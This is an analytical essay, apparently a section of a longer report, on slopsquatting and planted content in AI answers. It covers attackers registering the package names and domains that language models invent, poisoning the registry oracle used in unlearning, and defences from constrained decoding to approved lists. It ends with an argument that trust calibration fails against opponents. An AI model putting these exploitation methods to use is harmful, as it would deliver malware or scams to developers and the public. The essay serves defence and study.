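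*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids retraining. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and gives each possible next token a probability. PackMonitor leaves these probabilities alone until the model begins a `pip install` command. It then rules out every token that can't lead to a name on a fixed list, and lets the name end only when it fully matches a listed one. The list in the experiment held 706,618 names from PyPI.

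This prevents the model from giving an unlisted name in such a command. The share of invented names fell from between 3.3% and 8.4% to zero in all five small models tested. Their HumanEval scores didn't change, but they took 7% to 28% longer to answer. Liu and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned models from the 2024 study and confirmed the damage, finding drops of 27 percentage points for DeepSeek and 14 for CodeLlama.

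PackMonitor's guarantee covers install commands in a chat, but not the files in which projects list their packages, and nobody has tested PackMonitor in a coding agent. It also ensures only that a package exists. A model that has started to write a false name must finish with the name of a real package, which may be the wrong one.

The guarantee also depends on the list. Liu and colleagues suggest updating it regularly, since a model with an old list can't recommend new packages. But each update would add any fake package that an attacker had registered since the last one. The method would let a company avoid this by supplying a shorter list of packages it has reviewed.

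Other defences that work while the model is answering are less reliable. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven of them on eight small models in four programming languages. Retrieval did best, cutting the average hallucination rate from 29.7% to 18.1% and giving the lowest rate in 19 of the 32 combinations of model and language. In JavaScript, however, it made seven of the eight models worse, and the average rate rose by 12.7 percentage points. The researchers suspect a problem with how they set up the search for npm packages. Self-refinement and always choosing the most probable token each lowered the overall average to 25.6%. Three methods that choose tokens in more elaborate ways did not lower it.

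A model can also lower its error rate by recommending fewer packages. When Liu and colleagues combined retrieval with self-refinement, the share of CodeLlama's recommended packages that were invented fell from 6.3% to 1.3%, but the total it recommended also fell, from 1,004 to 231.

All seven defences performed poorly when the request already contained a false name, which could happen if the user copied it from someone else's instructions. Retrieval or self-refinement usually did best, probably because both can lead the model to reconsider the name. But in 12 of the 32 combinations, even the best result was above 50%. None of the false names was registered, so the test doesn't show how the defences would handle a name that an attacker had already registered.

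### Adaptive unlearning

In *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues try to get the benefit of fine-tuning without the damage. Their method, adaptive unlearning, repeats a series of steps. The model writes code for a prompt and lists the packages the code needs, and software checks each name against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the model's text close to what it was. Once a prompt stops producing invented names, the model rephrases it and the process continues, so that the model learns to handle more than one wording.

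The share of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% for one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on four programming tests rose slightly, from 67.0% to 68.6%, while the larger model's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. These results are much better than those of ordinary fine-tuning, but the test was narrow. The researchers trained the models on 20 prompts, chosen because they produced many invented names, and tested them on 40 rewordings of those prompts. This shows that the effect extends to new wordings, but the researchers didn't test whether it extends to new tasks.

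Spracklen and colleagues themselves point out a more serious weakness, which they call "oracle poisoning". The method counts a name as real if it is in the registry. If an attacker has registered an invented name before the training begins, the software labels the name as real, and the training makes the model more likely to give it. Nothing in the process would reveal the mistake. They advise using a copy of the registry that somebody has checked for such packages, but this requires a way to recognize them.

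Churilov estimates that a recent copy of the registry would mislabel few of his invented names, since people registered only about 1% of them within six months. Attackers had little reason to interfere with this kind of training at the time, and that share could rise if the method became common. But training done before a name is registered should still protect users afterwards, even if they never check anything.

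Researchers have tested these methods only on small models, so it is unclear how well they would work on the leading ones. Spracklen and colleagues sent their 2024 findings to OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, and all four replied that they would take them into account. Churilov later found that GPT-5.4-mini invented about as large a share of its package names as OpenAI's models did in 2024, so there is no clear sign that OpenAI has since adopted such a defence.

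### Registries

A registry can prevent anyone from taking a name, which a model maker cannot do. PyPI has a list of prohibited names and treats spellings that differ only in capitals, hyphens, underscores or dots as the same name. These rules already kept outsiders from registering more than half of the Python names Churilov sent to PyPI's security team.

Churilov had more trouble reaching npm. Its security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support site sent him to a bug bounty programme that wasn't suited to a list of names. He went instead to Socket, which could assess the names but not reserve them because it doesn't run npm. Churilov doesn't report that either registry later took any step to block the names that were still available.

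Reserving every invented name would be impractical, but reserving just the universal names could provide a lot of protection for little effort, because models suggest them so often. It would inconvenience honest programmers, since models tend to invent sensible names that somebody may want for a real project. A registry would also have to update its list as models change.

Registries can also block reuse of a package name after removing malware. npm does this with placeholders, which stop the attacker from reclaiming the name, and it had put them under 13 of the names that Churilov's models suggested. However, npm can add a placeholder only after somebody has found the malware, and people may have installed it by then. Coverage may also be incomplete, because the models suggested another 15 npm names whose packages had disappeared from the registry, and two of these had malware records.

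Malware records have the same delay. Security tools can compare a project's packages with a public database such as OSV and warn about any known to be malicious. This helps against packages that someone has already reported, but a new package with no record may be legitimate or may be undiscovered malware.

### Developers and their employers

Developers need to check more than whether a package exists. On 2 September 2026, Schipper looked up four package names on PyPI that models had given in an experiment in *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026). All four existed, but none belonged to the package the developer would have wanted.

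| Name the model gave | What PyPI has under that name | Package wanted |
|---|---|---|
| `pil` | A long-dormant package | `pillow` |
| `faiss` | A package with a single release, from 2019 | `faiss-cpu` |
| `tabula` | A tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012 | `tabula-py`, which extracts tables from PDF files |
| `haystack` | A tool for searching a program's memory, last updated in 2017 | `haystack-ai`, for building language-model applications |

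The result was certain in advance because Raj and Sahu had listed these names as examples of packages already on PyPI. The test therefore shows how little an existence check establishes, but not how often one fails. An age check would probably have passed the four packages too, since at least three have been on PyPI for more than seven years. Nothing suggests that any of the four is malicious.

Raj and Sahu built a detector that first checks whether a package name exists, then uses a trained classifier to examine ten features of the name and its PyPI entry. This second stage flagged the packages that were already on PyPI. It relied mostly on two features, whether the entry lists any maintainers and whether it links to GitHub. A simple rule based on these two did about as well as the classifier.

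The detector makes mistakes, though. PyPI's public data seldom shows a package's maintainers, so small legitimate projects can look suspicious, and new ones may look that way for months. Raj and Sahu haven't confirmed that every existing package it flagged is a poor imitation. They also didn't test the detector against attackers who make a fake package's entry look convincing. When the system rejected a model's answers, it switched to a larger model from the same family, which also failed in 71 of 85 cases.

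*Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) describes a detector that gives each package a probability of being invented or registered by an attacker, instead of a yes or no. A company might then have a person review anything above 20% and automatically block anything above 90%. In a test with prompts about obscure or invented libraries, the detector flagged ten answers that an existence check had passed. The answers involved two recently published packages with no named author, which the detector scored at about 30% each. Neither package had a malware record, and Hillah and colleagues stress that both may be legitimate young projects.

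The paper counted all ten flags as false alarms because it treated any name on PyPI as real. This scoring penalizes a detector for catching a fake name that someone has registered.

Hillah and colleagues also collected 1,134 answers to ordinary programming tasks, most of which used well-known libraries, and found no invented packages in any of them. If bad packages are rare, even a good detector mostly raises false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one recommended package in 1,000 is malicious, and that a detector always catches it but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each correct one, and people often stop paying attention to alarms that are usually wrong.

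Companies can also limit which packages anyone may install, whatever a model recommends. The strictest control is an approved list, which allows only packages that someone at the company has reviewed. It blocks an invented name whether or not an attacker has registered it, so it should work well against slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues consider a curated list more effective than a list of everything on the registry, but call it blunt and note that it needs constant updating. A developer who needs an unlisted package has to ask for it, and the protection then depends on how carefully someone reviews the request.

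Developers can pin the packages a project uses by recording the exact version of each one, often with a digital fingerprint of its files. Later installations must match that record. Pinning would protect an existing project from a tampered release like the litellm release of March 2026. It doesn't help a developer choose the right package, and if the developer chooses a fake, the project will keep installing it.

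A waiting period makes the installer refuse any release younger than a set number of days. The delay gives registries and security companies time to find malware before it reaches the project. This should work well against attacks that are discovered quickly, but one of the PromptMink packages had been on npm for about four months when it entered a trading program. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes, unless the company exempts them.

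Restricted install rights limit the damage if the other controls fail. A company can have agents install and run new packages in an isolated environment that contains no passwords or private files. In the inequality for when to check an answer, *p* × *L* > *c*, this lowers the loss *L* but not the chance *p* of a mistake. Isolation works even if nobody recognizes the fake package, but it stops protecting the company if the code later goes into its product with the malicious package included.

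These four controls are reasonable given how they work, but evidence is lacking on how much they help against invented package names. The studies described above measure models and detectors, not whether companies with these controls install fewer malicious packages.

### Brands and search services

In defensive registration, a company registers the web addresses that models invent for it. This fully protects each name while the company holds it. Eriksen did the same with the npm package name `react-codeshift`, so anyone who later followed the false instructions got his harmless package.

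Covering every name is harder. Unit 42's watch list had about 270 unregistered domains per brand, which would cost some $2,700 a year at an assumed price of $10 each. A bank could easily afford that, but a small shop might not, and other models would invent other domains. Most of the names may also never reach a customer, because Unit 42 used prompts designed to produce as many as possible. A company would do better to ask several models the questions its customers ask and register the few domains that keep coming up.

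A company can monitor new domain registrations. Unit 42 detected the Montana Empire domain on the day someone registered it, much sooner than phishing domains are usually detected. That result is promising, but it is one case. Even after an early warning, the company has to persuade a registrar or hosting provider to take the site down, and customers may visit it in the meantime.

Neither measure helps against content planted on a site that somebody else legitimately owns. Search services can do more than brands about this, for example by ranking reliable sources higher. The best evidence for doing so is indirect and comes from the experiment with altered user comments, in which authoritative health sites seemed to keep the altered page out of the results about weight-loss supplements.

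Ranking can't fill a data void, because there may be no reliable page to put first. It can also place planted material high in the results because the host site is reputable, as when scammers put false phone numbers on university websites. A search service shouldn't always prefer a company's own pages either, since an independent source is often more honest about a product's faults.

A service could keep a verified record of the phone numbers and login addresses that each organisation has confirmed, and show only those instead of taking details from whatever page a search returned. This should be a strong defence against campaigns such as Dark Sourcery, because publishing more pages wouldn't change the record. But the service would need a safe way to confirm who represents each organisation, and it would have to decline to answer when it had no record. Small organisations might be the last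 to get a verified record, even though models did worse with their login addresses in Netcraft's test. There are no published results for such a system in AI answers.

### The disclosure problem

A list of the names that models invent would help with many of these defences. Registries could reserve the names, companies could monitor them, and developers could check suggestions against them. But attackers could use the same list to choose which names to register.

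Researchers differ in how much they publish about invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts and code but share their main list of invented names only with verified researchers. They also chose not to register empty packages as a test because they thought doing so would mislead people and waste the registry's resources. Churilov printed some invented names in earlier versions of his paper, but the current version adds none that an outsider could register. Raj and Sahu printed many names and released their full results, including the record of every run.

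Keeping a list secret offers limited protection, since an attacker can question the same models and compile another. A well-funded group could afford a survey like Churilov's. Secrecy still makes attacks harder for people with less money or skill and delays everyone else, but it also prevents developers from checking their packages against the list.

Even a careful researcher can publish a list by mistake, as Churilov did. He didn't notice until July. He removed the list from the current version of his repository in August, but it remained in older versions until November. His test for an effect on registrations was too small to show whether this did any harm.

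It is probably safest to tell the registry first, let it reserve the names it considers risky, and publish the names afterwards. Attackers can't use a reserved name, so publishing it can only help. Churilov follows a similar rule when he prints invented npm names whose prefixes already belong to other organisations. Telling the registry first works only if the registry can receive such reports and is willing to act on them, and npm's reporting system failed at the first step. No list like PyPI's list of prohibited names covers every web domain registrar, so somebody would have to buy each invented domain and keep paying for it.

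## Is trust calibration a security problem?

Most of these defences change the model, the registry or the developer's machine. Research on automation has concentrated on the user instead, and its usual advice is to rely on a system only as far as its reliability warrants. There is a simple argument that this advice fails once somebody sets out to profit from the system's mistakes. It has five premises:

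1. Trust calibration sets how far people rely on a system by how reliable it has been.
2. Outsiders can foresee some of the system's errors.
3. An outsider can change what an error costs without changing how often it occurs.
4. Outsiders gain enough from this to do it.
5. Outsiders can supply the signs that people use to check an answer.

If all five premises hold, a person can match their reliance to a system's average accuracy and still face a loss that the accuracy doesn't limit. For package names, the argument convincingly shows what an attacker could do. The fourth premise is the weakest, because there is little evidence that invented names benefit attackers more than older methods do.

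### Accidents and opponents

Engineers often distinguish safety, which protects against accidents, from security, which protects against people who intend harm. Schneier's (2001) *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* explains the difference with two imaginary computers. A reliable program must handle random errors, as if it ran on "Murphy's computer", where anything that can go wrong does. Security engineers face what Anderson and Roger Needham called "programming Satan's computer", where an opponent chooses which errors occur and when.

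*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives an example from messaging. Alice sends Bob a message along with a checksum, a short number that she calculates from the text. Bob repeats the calculation, and if noise on the line has altered the message, his result will almost certainly differ from hers. But the checksum doesn't stop Eve, who can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To guard against Eve, Alice needs an authentication code, which she calculates with a secret key that only she and Bob have.

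Checking that a package exists is like using a checksum, because an attacker can make the check succeed by registering the name.

Slopsquatting fits awkwardly into the definitions that Lin and colleagues propose. They define AI security as an AI system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. A slopsquatter attacks none of these, and the model behaves exactly as it did before, so by this definition a model could be perfectly secure while sending its users to malware. That may help explain why several AI companies told Spira and colleagues that invented repository addresses fell outside their reward programmes. Lin and colleagues also describe a case closer to slopsquatting, in which a safety flaw becomes a security risk because an adversary exploits an AI system's predictable biases. In these terms, an invented name is a safety flaw that becomes a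 security risk when an attacker registers it.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) argues that many AI safety measures reduce accidental harm but don't withstand adversaries. The same may be true of trust calibration, which could fail against an attacker and still do the job researchers developed it for.

### Past reliability and foreseeable errors

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, point out that calibration requires a stable standard and a way to know which answers are correct. In a typical experiment, researchers vary the system's reliability and count how often people follow its advice, so they control the standard. Outside the lab, users can judge a system by little except how its earlier answers turned out.

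The first premise therefore describes the usual practice better than it describes the theory. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) defines calibration by what a system can do under the conditions users encounter, which can differ from past conditions. In Lee and See's account, people can also base trust on a system's purpose, not just its record.

Benk and Sokol show that a tool's accuracy can be a poor guide to the loss from following its advice, even without an attacker. In their example, a decision tool correctly tells a hiker which of two paths is shorter as a storm approaches. The hiker takes that path, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. An attacker makes this problem worse because, unlike the storm, an attacker can choose where to wait based on the path the tool recommends.

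To do that, the attacker has to know the recommendation in advance. This second premise is well supported for package names, since some invented names come back every time someone repeats the question, and five models from four companies shared 104 of them. Many others appeared only once or twice, but the premise requires only that some errors are foreseeable. Attackers who plant content don't need this premise. They have to foresee which questions people will ask and which sites an AI system will read, but not which errors the model would otherwise make.

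### A thousand package suggestions

Registering an invented package name doesn't change the model, so it can't change how often the model suggests it. Suppose an assistant suggests 1,000 packages from memory and a developer tries to install them all. Also suppose that 4% of the names are invented, within the range for Churilov's five models, and that strangers have registered 1% of the invented names, about the share in his study after six months.

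| What happens | Nobody registers invented names | Strangers have registered 1% of them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer gets a real package that the model meant | 960 | 960 |
| The installation fails | 40 | 39.6 |
| The developer installs a stranger's package | 0 | 0.4 |
| Accuracy of the suggestions | 96% | 96% |

The assistant is right equally often in both cases. But in the second, an average of one in every 2,500 suggestions a developer follows leads to an installation that could run a stranger's code. A score that counted every existing package as correct would even rise slightly, to 96.04%.

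Most of these registrations may be harmless, since between one and 23 of the 25 that Churilov found could be malicious. If the same proportions apply here, the developer would install one malicious package for every 2,700 to 62,500 suggestions.

The example also assumes that every real package is safe and suitable, which isn't always true, that the developer never checks a name, and that the assistant never searches the web. Finally, it assumes that the model gives the names strangers registered as often, on average, as the unregistered ones. That is reasonable, since strangers registered about 1% of both the universal names and the rest, but 25 registrations are too few for a precise estimate.

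Let *p* be the share of suggestions that are invented, *r* the share of those that lead to a malicious package, *L*₀ the cost of a failed installation and *L*₁ the cost of a compromise. If the other registered packages do no more harm than a failed installation, the average loss per suggestion is

*p* × [(1 − *r*) × *L*₀ + *r* × *L*₁].

A user who calibrates trust to an AI's accuracy learns its error rate, *p*, but an attacker changes *r*, the share of errors that are exploited. The loss from an exploited error, *L*₁, can be far larger than the loss from an ordinary one, *L*₀. With *p* fixed at 4%, the average loss can be anywhere from 0.04 × *L*₀ to 0.04 × *L*₁, depending on *r*. Accuracy therefore limits the loss only if something else limits *L*₁, such as running new packages in an isolated environment.

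If each failed installation wastes a minute, the 40 failures waste 40 minutes in total. At the highest estimate of malicious packages, the developer would lose more time to compromises than to failed installations if each compromise took just under two hours to fix. At the lowest estimate, each would have to take about 42 hours. Replacing every stolen password and checking what an intruder did could easily take two hours, and in a company it could take far more than 42.

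The attacker also makes it harder for the developer to learn when the model is wrong. A failed installation exposes the model's error, but a malicious package that installs smoothly looks like another correct suggestion. As a result, the most harmful errors are the least likely to lower the developer's trust.

The third premise fits planted content less well, because the attacker creates the error and so makes errors more frequent. But a false phone number for one airline hardly changes a chatbot's accuracy across everything people ask, so average accuracy is still a poor guide for the traveller who calls that number.

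### What attackers pay and earn

An attack on an invented name makes money if

*n* × *s* × *v* > *k*,

where *n* is the number of people who receive the name, *s* is the share who follow it without an adequate check, *v* is the average gain from each victim and *k* is the cost.

These attacks cost little. Churilov notes that uploads are free and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews a newcomer's first package. His whole survey cost about $1,160. If an attacker made a hypothetical $100 from each victim, 12 victims would cover that. Web domains cost money, but Unit 42 describes registration as cheap and nearly instant, and the fraudulent sites it observed went live within hours of registration.

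Nobody has published what a slopsquatter has earned. Churilov concludes that error rates of 3.6% to 5.0% keep slopsquatting "economically viable", but he infers this from free registration and the steady supply of errors, and gives no income figures.

Covering the cost isn't enough, either, because attackers could spend the same time on something more profitable.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Known results |
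|---|---|---|
| Slopsquatting | A free account and a list of invented names | One malicious package in Churilov's study, and no published earnings |
| Phantom domains | A registration fee and a list of invented domains | Working phishing sites, but no evidence that models sent anyone to them |
| Dependency confusion | The names of a company's internal packages | Birsan got into more than 35 companies and earned over $130,000 in rewards |
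| Tampering with a trusted package | A way to publish a release of it | The litellm release sent cloud credentials to the attacker |
| Fake support numbers in AI answers | Pages or posts on public sites | Call centres that overcharge callers, with unknown total earnings |

The companies Birsan warned paid his rewards, so the sums aren't criminal earnings, but they show how much those companies thought such access was worth. Attackers who tamper with a trusted package can reach the users it already has. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, reports that Amazon blames a North Korean group for a surge in such attacks on software that millions of developers use every week. Amazon says attackers are only beginning to probe AI-based code systems.

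A slopsquatter, who registers package names that models invent, has to wait for a model to recommend one to somebody. Eriksen's `react-codeshift` got two or three downloads a day, and only a few names are likely to do as well as `huggingface-cli`. If invented names were very profitable, attackers would probably have registered more than 1% of them in six months, since registration is free. They may not have noticed the opportunity, or they may have noticed it and preferred something else.

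Agents could raise the return, because they can follow an invented name without hesitating. The evidence for this comes from researchers' demonstrations, such as the one described in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026). North Korean hackers have already spent months on packages that may be meant to attract coding agents, which suggests that they expect a return. The fourth premise is also better supported for fraud through planted content. The scammers behind Dark Sourcery published thousands of new posts a day, which they would be unlikely to keep doing at a loss.

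### Signs that an attacker can supply

The fifth premise is true of the most common checks, because an attacker can create a package, write its documentation and put up a convincing website.

Explanations can be just as misleading. Fan and colleagues left an AI system's wrong answers unchanged and altered only the explanations. The more than 200 participants reported trusting wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right answers with ordinary ones. The most effective explanations resembled expert advice, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning suited to the subject. People were more vulnerable on harder tasks and in medicine and business, and less so in mathematics and law.

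Fan and colleagues treat trust calibration directly as a security problem. They propose measuring an attack's success by people's trust in wrong answers, much as researchers on adversarial examples count a model's wrong predictions. But their attacker can rewrite the model's explanation, for instance by tampering with the software between the model and the user. An attacker who only registers a package name can't do that, although the model may give a persuasive explanation of its own when it recommends the package.

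Some signs are harder to fake, such as a package's age, a link from the project's official website or the phone number on a bank card. They serve the same purpose as the secret key in Alice's message, because they depend on something the attacker doesn't have. The premise therefore holds for the checks people usually make, but not for all the checks available to them.

### How OWASP classifies overreliance

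The non-profit OWASP publishes lists of the ten main security risks for different kinds of software. Its lists for AI don't separate accidents from attacks as neatly as Lin and colleagues do. *LLM09:2025 Misinformation*, the ninth entry in the 2025 list for language-model applications, calls overreliance "a related issue" that makes misinformation more harmful. Overreliance previously had its own entry, according to the security company Indusface.

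The OWASP entry describes two scenarios. In the first, attackers find package names that coding assistants often invent and publish malware under them. In the second, which involves no attacker, a company's medical chatbot gives poor advice that harms patients, and the company loses a lawsuit. Lin and colleagues would class the first as a security problem and the second as a safety problem. OWASP groups them because the user makes the same mistake in both, and it recommends much the same remedies, including cross-checking with trusted sources.

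OWASP (2025) released a separate list of risks for agents that December, with input from more than 100 security specialists and organisations. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines the ninth entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", as abusing a user's trust and deference to authority to obtain unsafe approvals or sensitive information. Here the attacker exploits the misplaced trust itself. Slopsquatting could also come under the fourth entry, on supply chains, because the agent installs a malicious component.

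Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that the ten entries respond to real incidents. They name an example for six of them, but not for trust exploitation. For that entry, they say only that polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions.

OWASP (2026) replaced its Top 10 list for language models in August, and Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. The current definition covers false information credible enough to influence an automated process or an agent as well as a person (Infosecurity Magazine, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, and a collection of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases counts for the rest. Misinformation ranked near the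 bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data, the widest gap between the two for any risk on the list.

The ranking shows that wrong answers do more damage than many practitioners expect, but not how much of that damage attackers cause, because the definition of misinformation includes errors that nobody exploited. For example, an assistant that wastes an engineer's afternoon by reporting a non-existent bug has caused harm through misinformation. The ranking alone therefore doesn't support the fourth premise.

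### Ordinary supply-chain security

A security engineer might object that none of this is new. A name in an open registry has never proved who is behind a package, and attackers exploited that long before chatbots existed. The same controls, such as a list of approved packages, stop a malicious package whether the developer got its name from a model, a colleague or a typing error. On this view, companies should fix how they install software, and their employees' trust in AI is irrelevant.

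For packages, this is mostly right, and it is good advice on where to spend money. But it overlooks where the developer got the recommendation. It is usually reasonable for a developer following a colleague or a tutorial to assume that someone has installed the package and found that it worked, although Eriksen's experience with a database manual shows that this assumption can fail. When a model invents a name, nobody may ever have used a package called that, even though the recommendation looks the same. A developer who treats the two sources alike is making a mistake about AI as well as about registries.

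The objection also applies only to software. A traveller who gets a scammer's phone number from a chatbot isn't installing anything, and no approved list limits which numbers they can call.

### The small amount of documented harm

More than three years after Lanyado's first test, nobody has confirmed a victim of slopsquatting. One could conclude that the danger is mostly theoretical and that constant checking would burden people more than the attacks do.

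The worked example gives this objection considerable support. At five minutes each, checking all 1,000 suggestions would take about 83 hours. Even if the check caught every malicious package, it would save time only if a compromise would waste more than about 225 hours at the highest estimate of malicious packages, or about 5,200 hours at the lowest. Checking only unfamiliar packages is easier to justify. If there are 100, including all the invented names, the figures fall to about 21 and 480 hours. Checking those packages may be worthwhile for a company whose developers can reach customers' data, but perhaps not for a hobbyist.

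A low incident count can hide a serious risk. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have fallen out of OWASP's top ten if incidents alone had decided the ranking, and that OWASP attributes the low count to security teams' efforts to stop it. That explanation is less convincing for slopsquatting, since few companies seem to have put comparable effort into stopping it. A better reason to be cautious about low slopsquatting counts is that victims are hard to trace.

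But the present level of harm depends on what attackers choose to do, so accuracy can't guarantee safety. If attackers registered 10% of the invented names and put malware under all of them, the developer in the example would install four malicious packages per 1,000 suggestions. The assistant would still be 96% accurate, so its performance would not reveal the change.

### Search and better models

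Technical progress may make invented names rare. Cursor's agent usually found the right repository when it searched first, and Churilov excluded agents that could search, partly because looking names up could eliminate the errors. If models stop inventing names, outsiders will have no invented names to predict, and the second premise will fail.

This is probably the best reason to expect slopsquatting to remain a minor problem. If *p* falls from 4% to 0.4% and nothing else changes, the loss falls tenfold, and attackers have less reason to register names. But agents don't always search, and without search the models Churilov tested did no better than the stronger models of 2024.

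Search also exposes a system to planted content. If invented names become rare, attackers may rely more on planting content, and users who have learned that their assistant no longer makes things up may have less reason to suspect this kind of attack.

### Calibration that includes opponents

A trust researcher could accept all five premises and still reject the conclusion, because the definition of calibration isn't limited to accidents. If calibration concerns performance under the conditions users encounter, those conditions include attackers, and a user who ignores them is badly calibrated.

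*CRiDiT* (2026), which describes a system for testing calibration while people use AI, shows what this would require. It calculates

Δ = *H* − *M*,

where *H* is an estimate of the user's trust and *M* is an estimate of the machine's trustworthiness. If Δ is greater than a threshold *τ*, the system treats this as overtrust and warns the user. Designers can set a lower threshold where the risk is higher. For instance, a user with a trust score of 0.90 in a machine rated 0.85 gets no warning if *τ* is 0.10, but does if *τ* is 0.03.

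Lowering the threshold wouldn't help the developer in the worked example. If *M* measures only accuracy, it is 0.96. A perfectly calibrated developer also has a trust score of 0.96, so Δ is zero and no threshold produces a warning. To account for opponents, the designers would have to make *M* reflect who controls the things the machine recommends.

They could do this, but it would make *M* harder to estimate and less stable. People later registered some of the invented names that Churilov had not published. The median delay was 89 days, and the shortest was 13. A recommendation that was harmless during testing may therefore lead to malware three months later, even if the model hasn't changed.

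The attacker's decision also depends on the users. In the inequality for when an attack is profitable, *s* is the share of people who skip an adequate check. If more people trust the assistant, *s* rises and attacks become more profitable, which makes the assistant less worthy of that trust. If most people check, attackers may give up, which also protects the few who don't check. Users therefore can't calibrate their trust to a fixed level of risk, because their collective trust helps determine that level.

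Benk and Sokol argue that calibration works best for what decision theorists call small-world problems, where people know the possible outcomes. Installing a package looks like one, because the name either works or doesn't. An attacker adds a third outcome, in which the name works but the package is malicious, and the user usually can't estimate how likely that is.

They also point out that people can deal with uncertainty by adopting a rule in advance instead of relying on trust in AI. A developer who always tries new packages in an isolated environment doesn't need to know how often the assistant is wrong or how many package names attackers control. Calibration can still help people decide which tasks need such a rule. The objection therefore works against the view that calibration should be abandoned, but not against the narrower claim that calibrating to average accuracy isn't enough.

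### Who should carry the burden

Some people will find this discussion unfair to users, because a developer didn't choose the registry's rules and a traveller can't inspect the pages behind a chatbot's answer. The companies that run these systems can see far more and can fix a problem once for everybody. If 10,000 people each spend five minutes checking the same package name, they spend about 833 hours on a problem the registry could fix by reserving the name.

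The argument supports this view more than it opposes it. If a perfectly calibrated user can still suffer a large loss, teaching users to calibrate can't be the main protection. OWASP's 2026 list similarly tells developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is wrong.

Providers can't take the whole burden off users, because they don't know what each user stands to lose. The same package might be harmless on a student's spare laptop and disastrous on a machine that holds a hospital's passwords. Someone at the hospital has to decide what an assistant may install there. Many providers also haven't accepted their share of the work, so much of the loss still falls on users and their employers.
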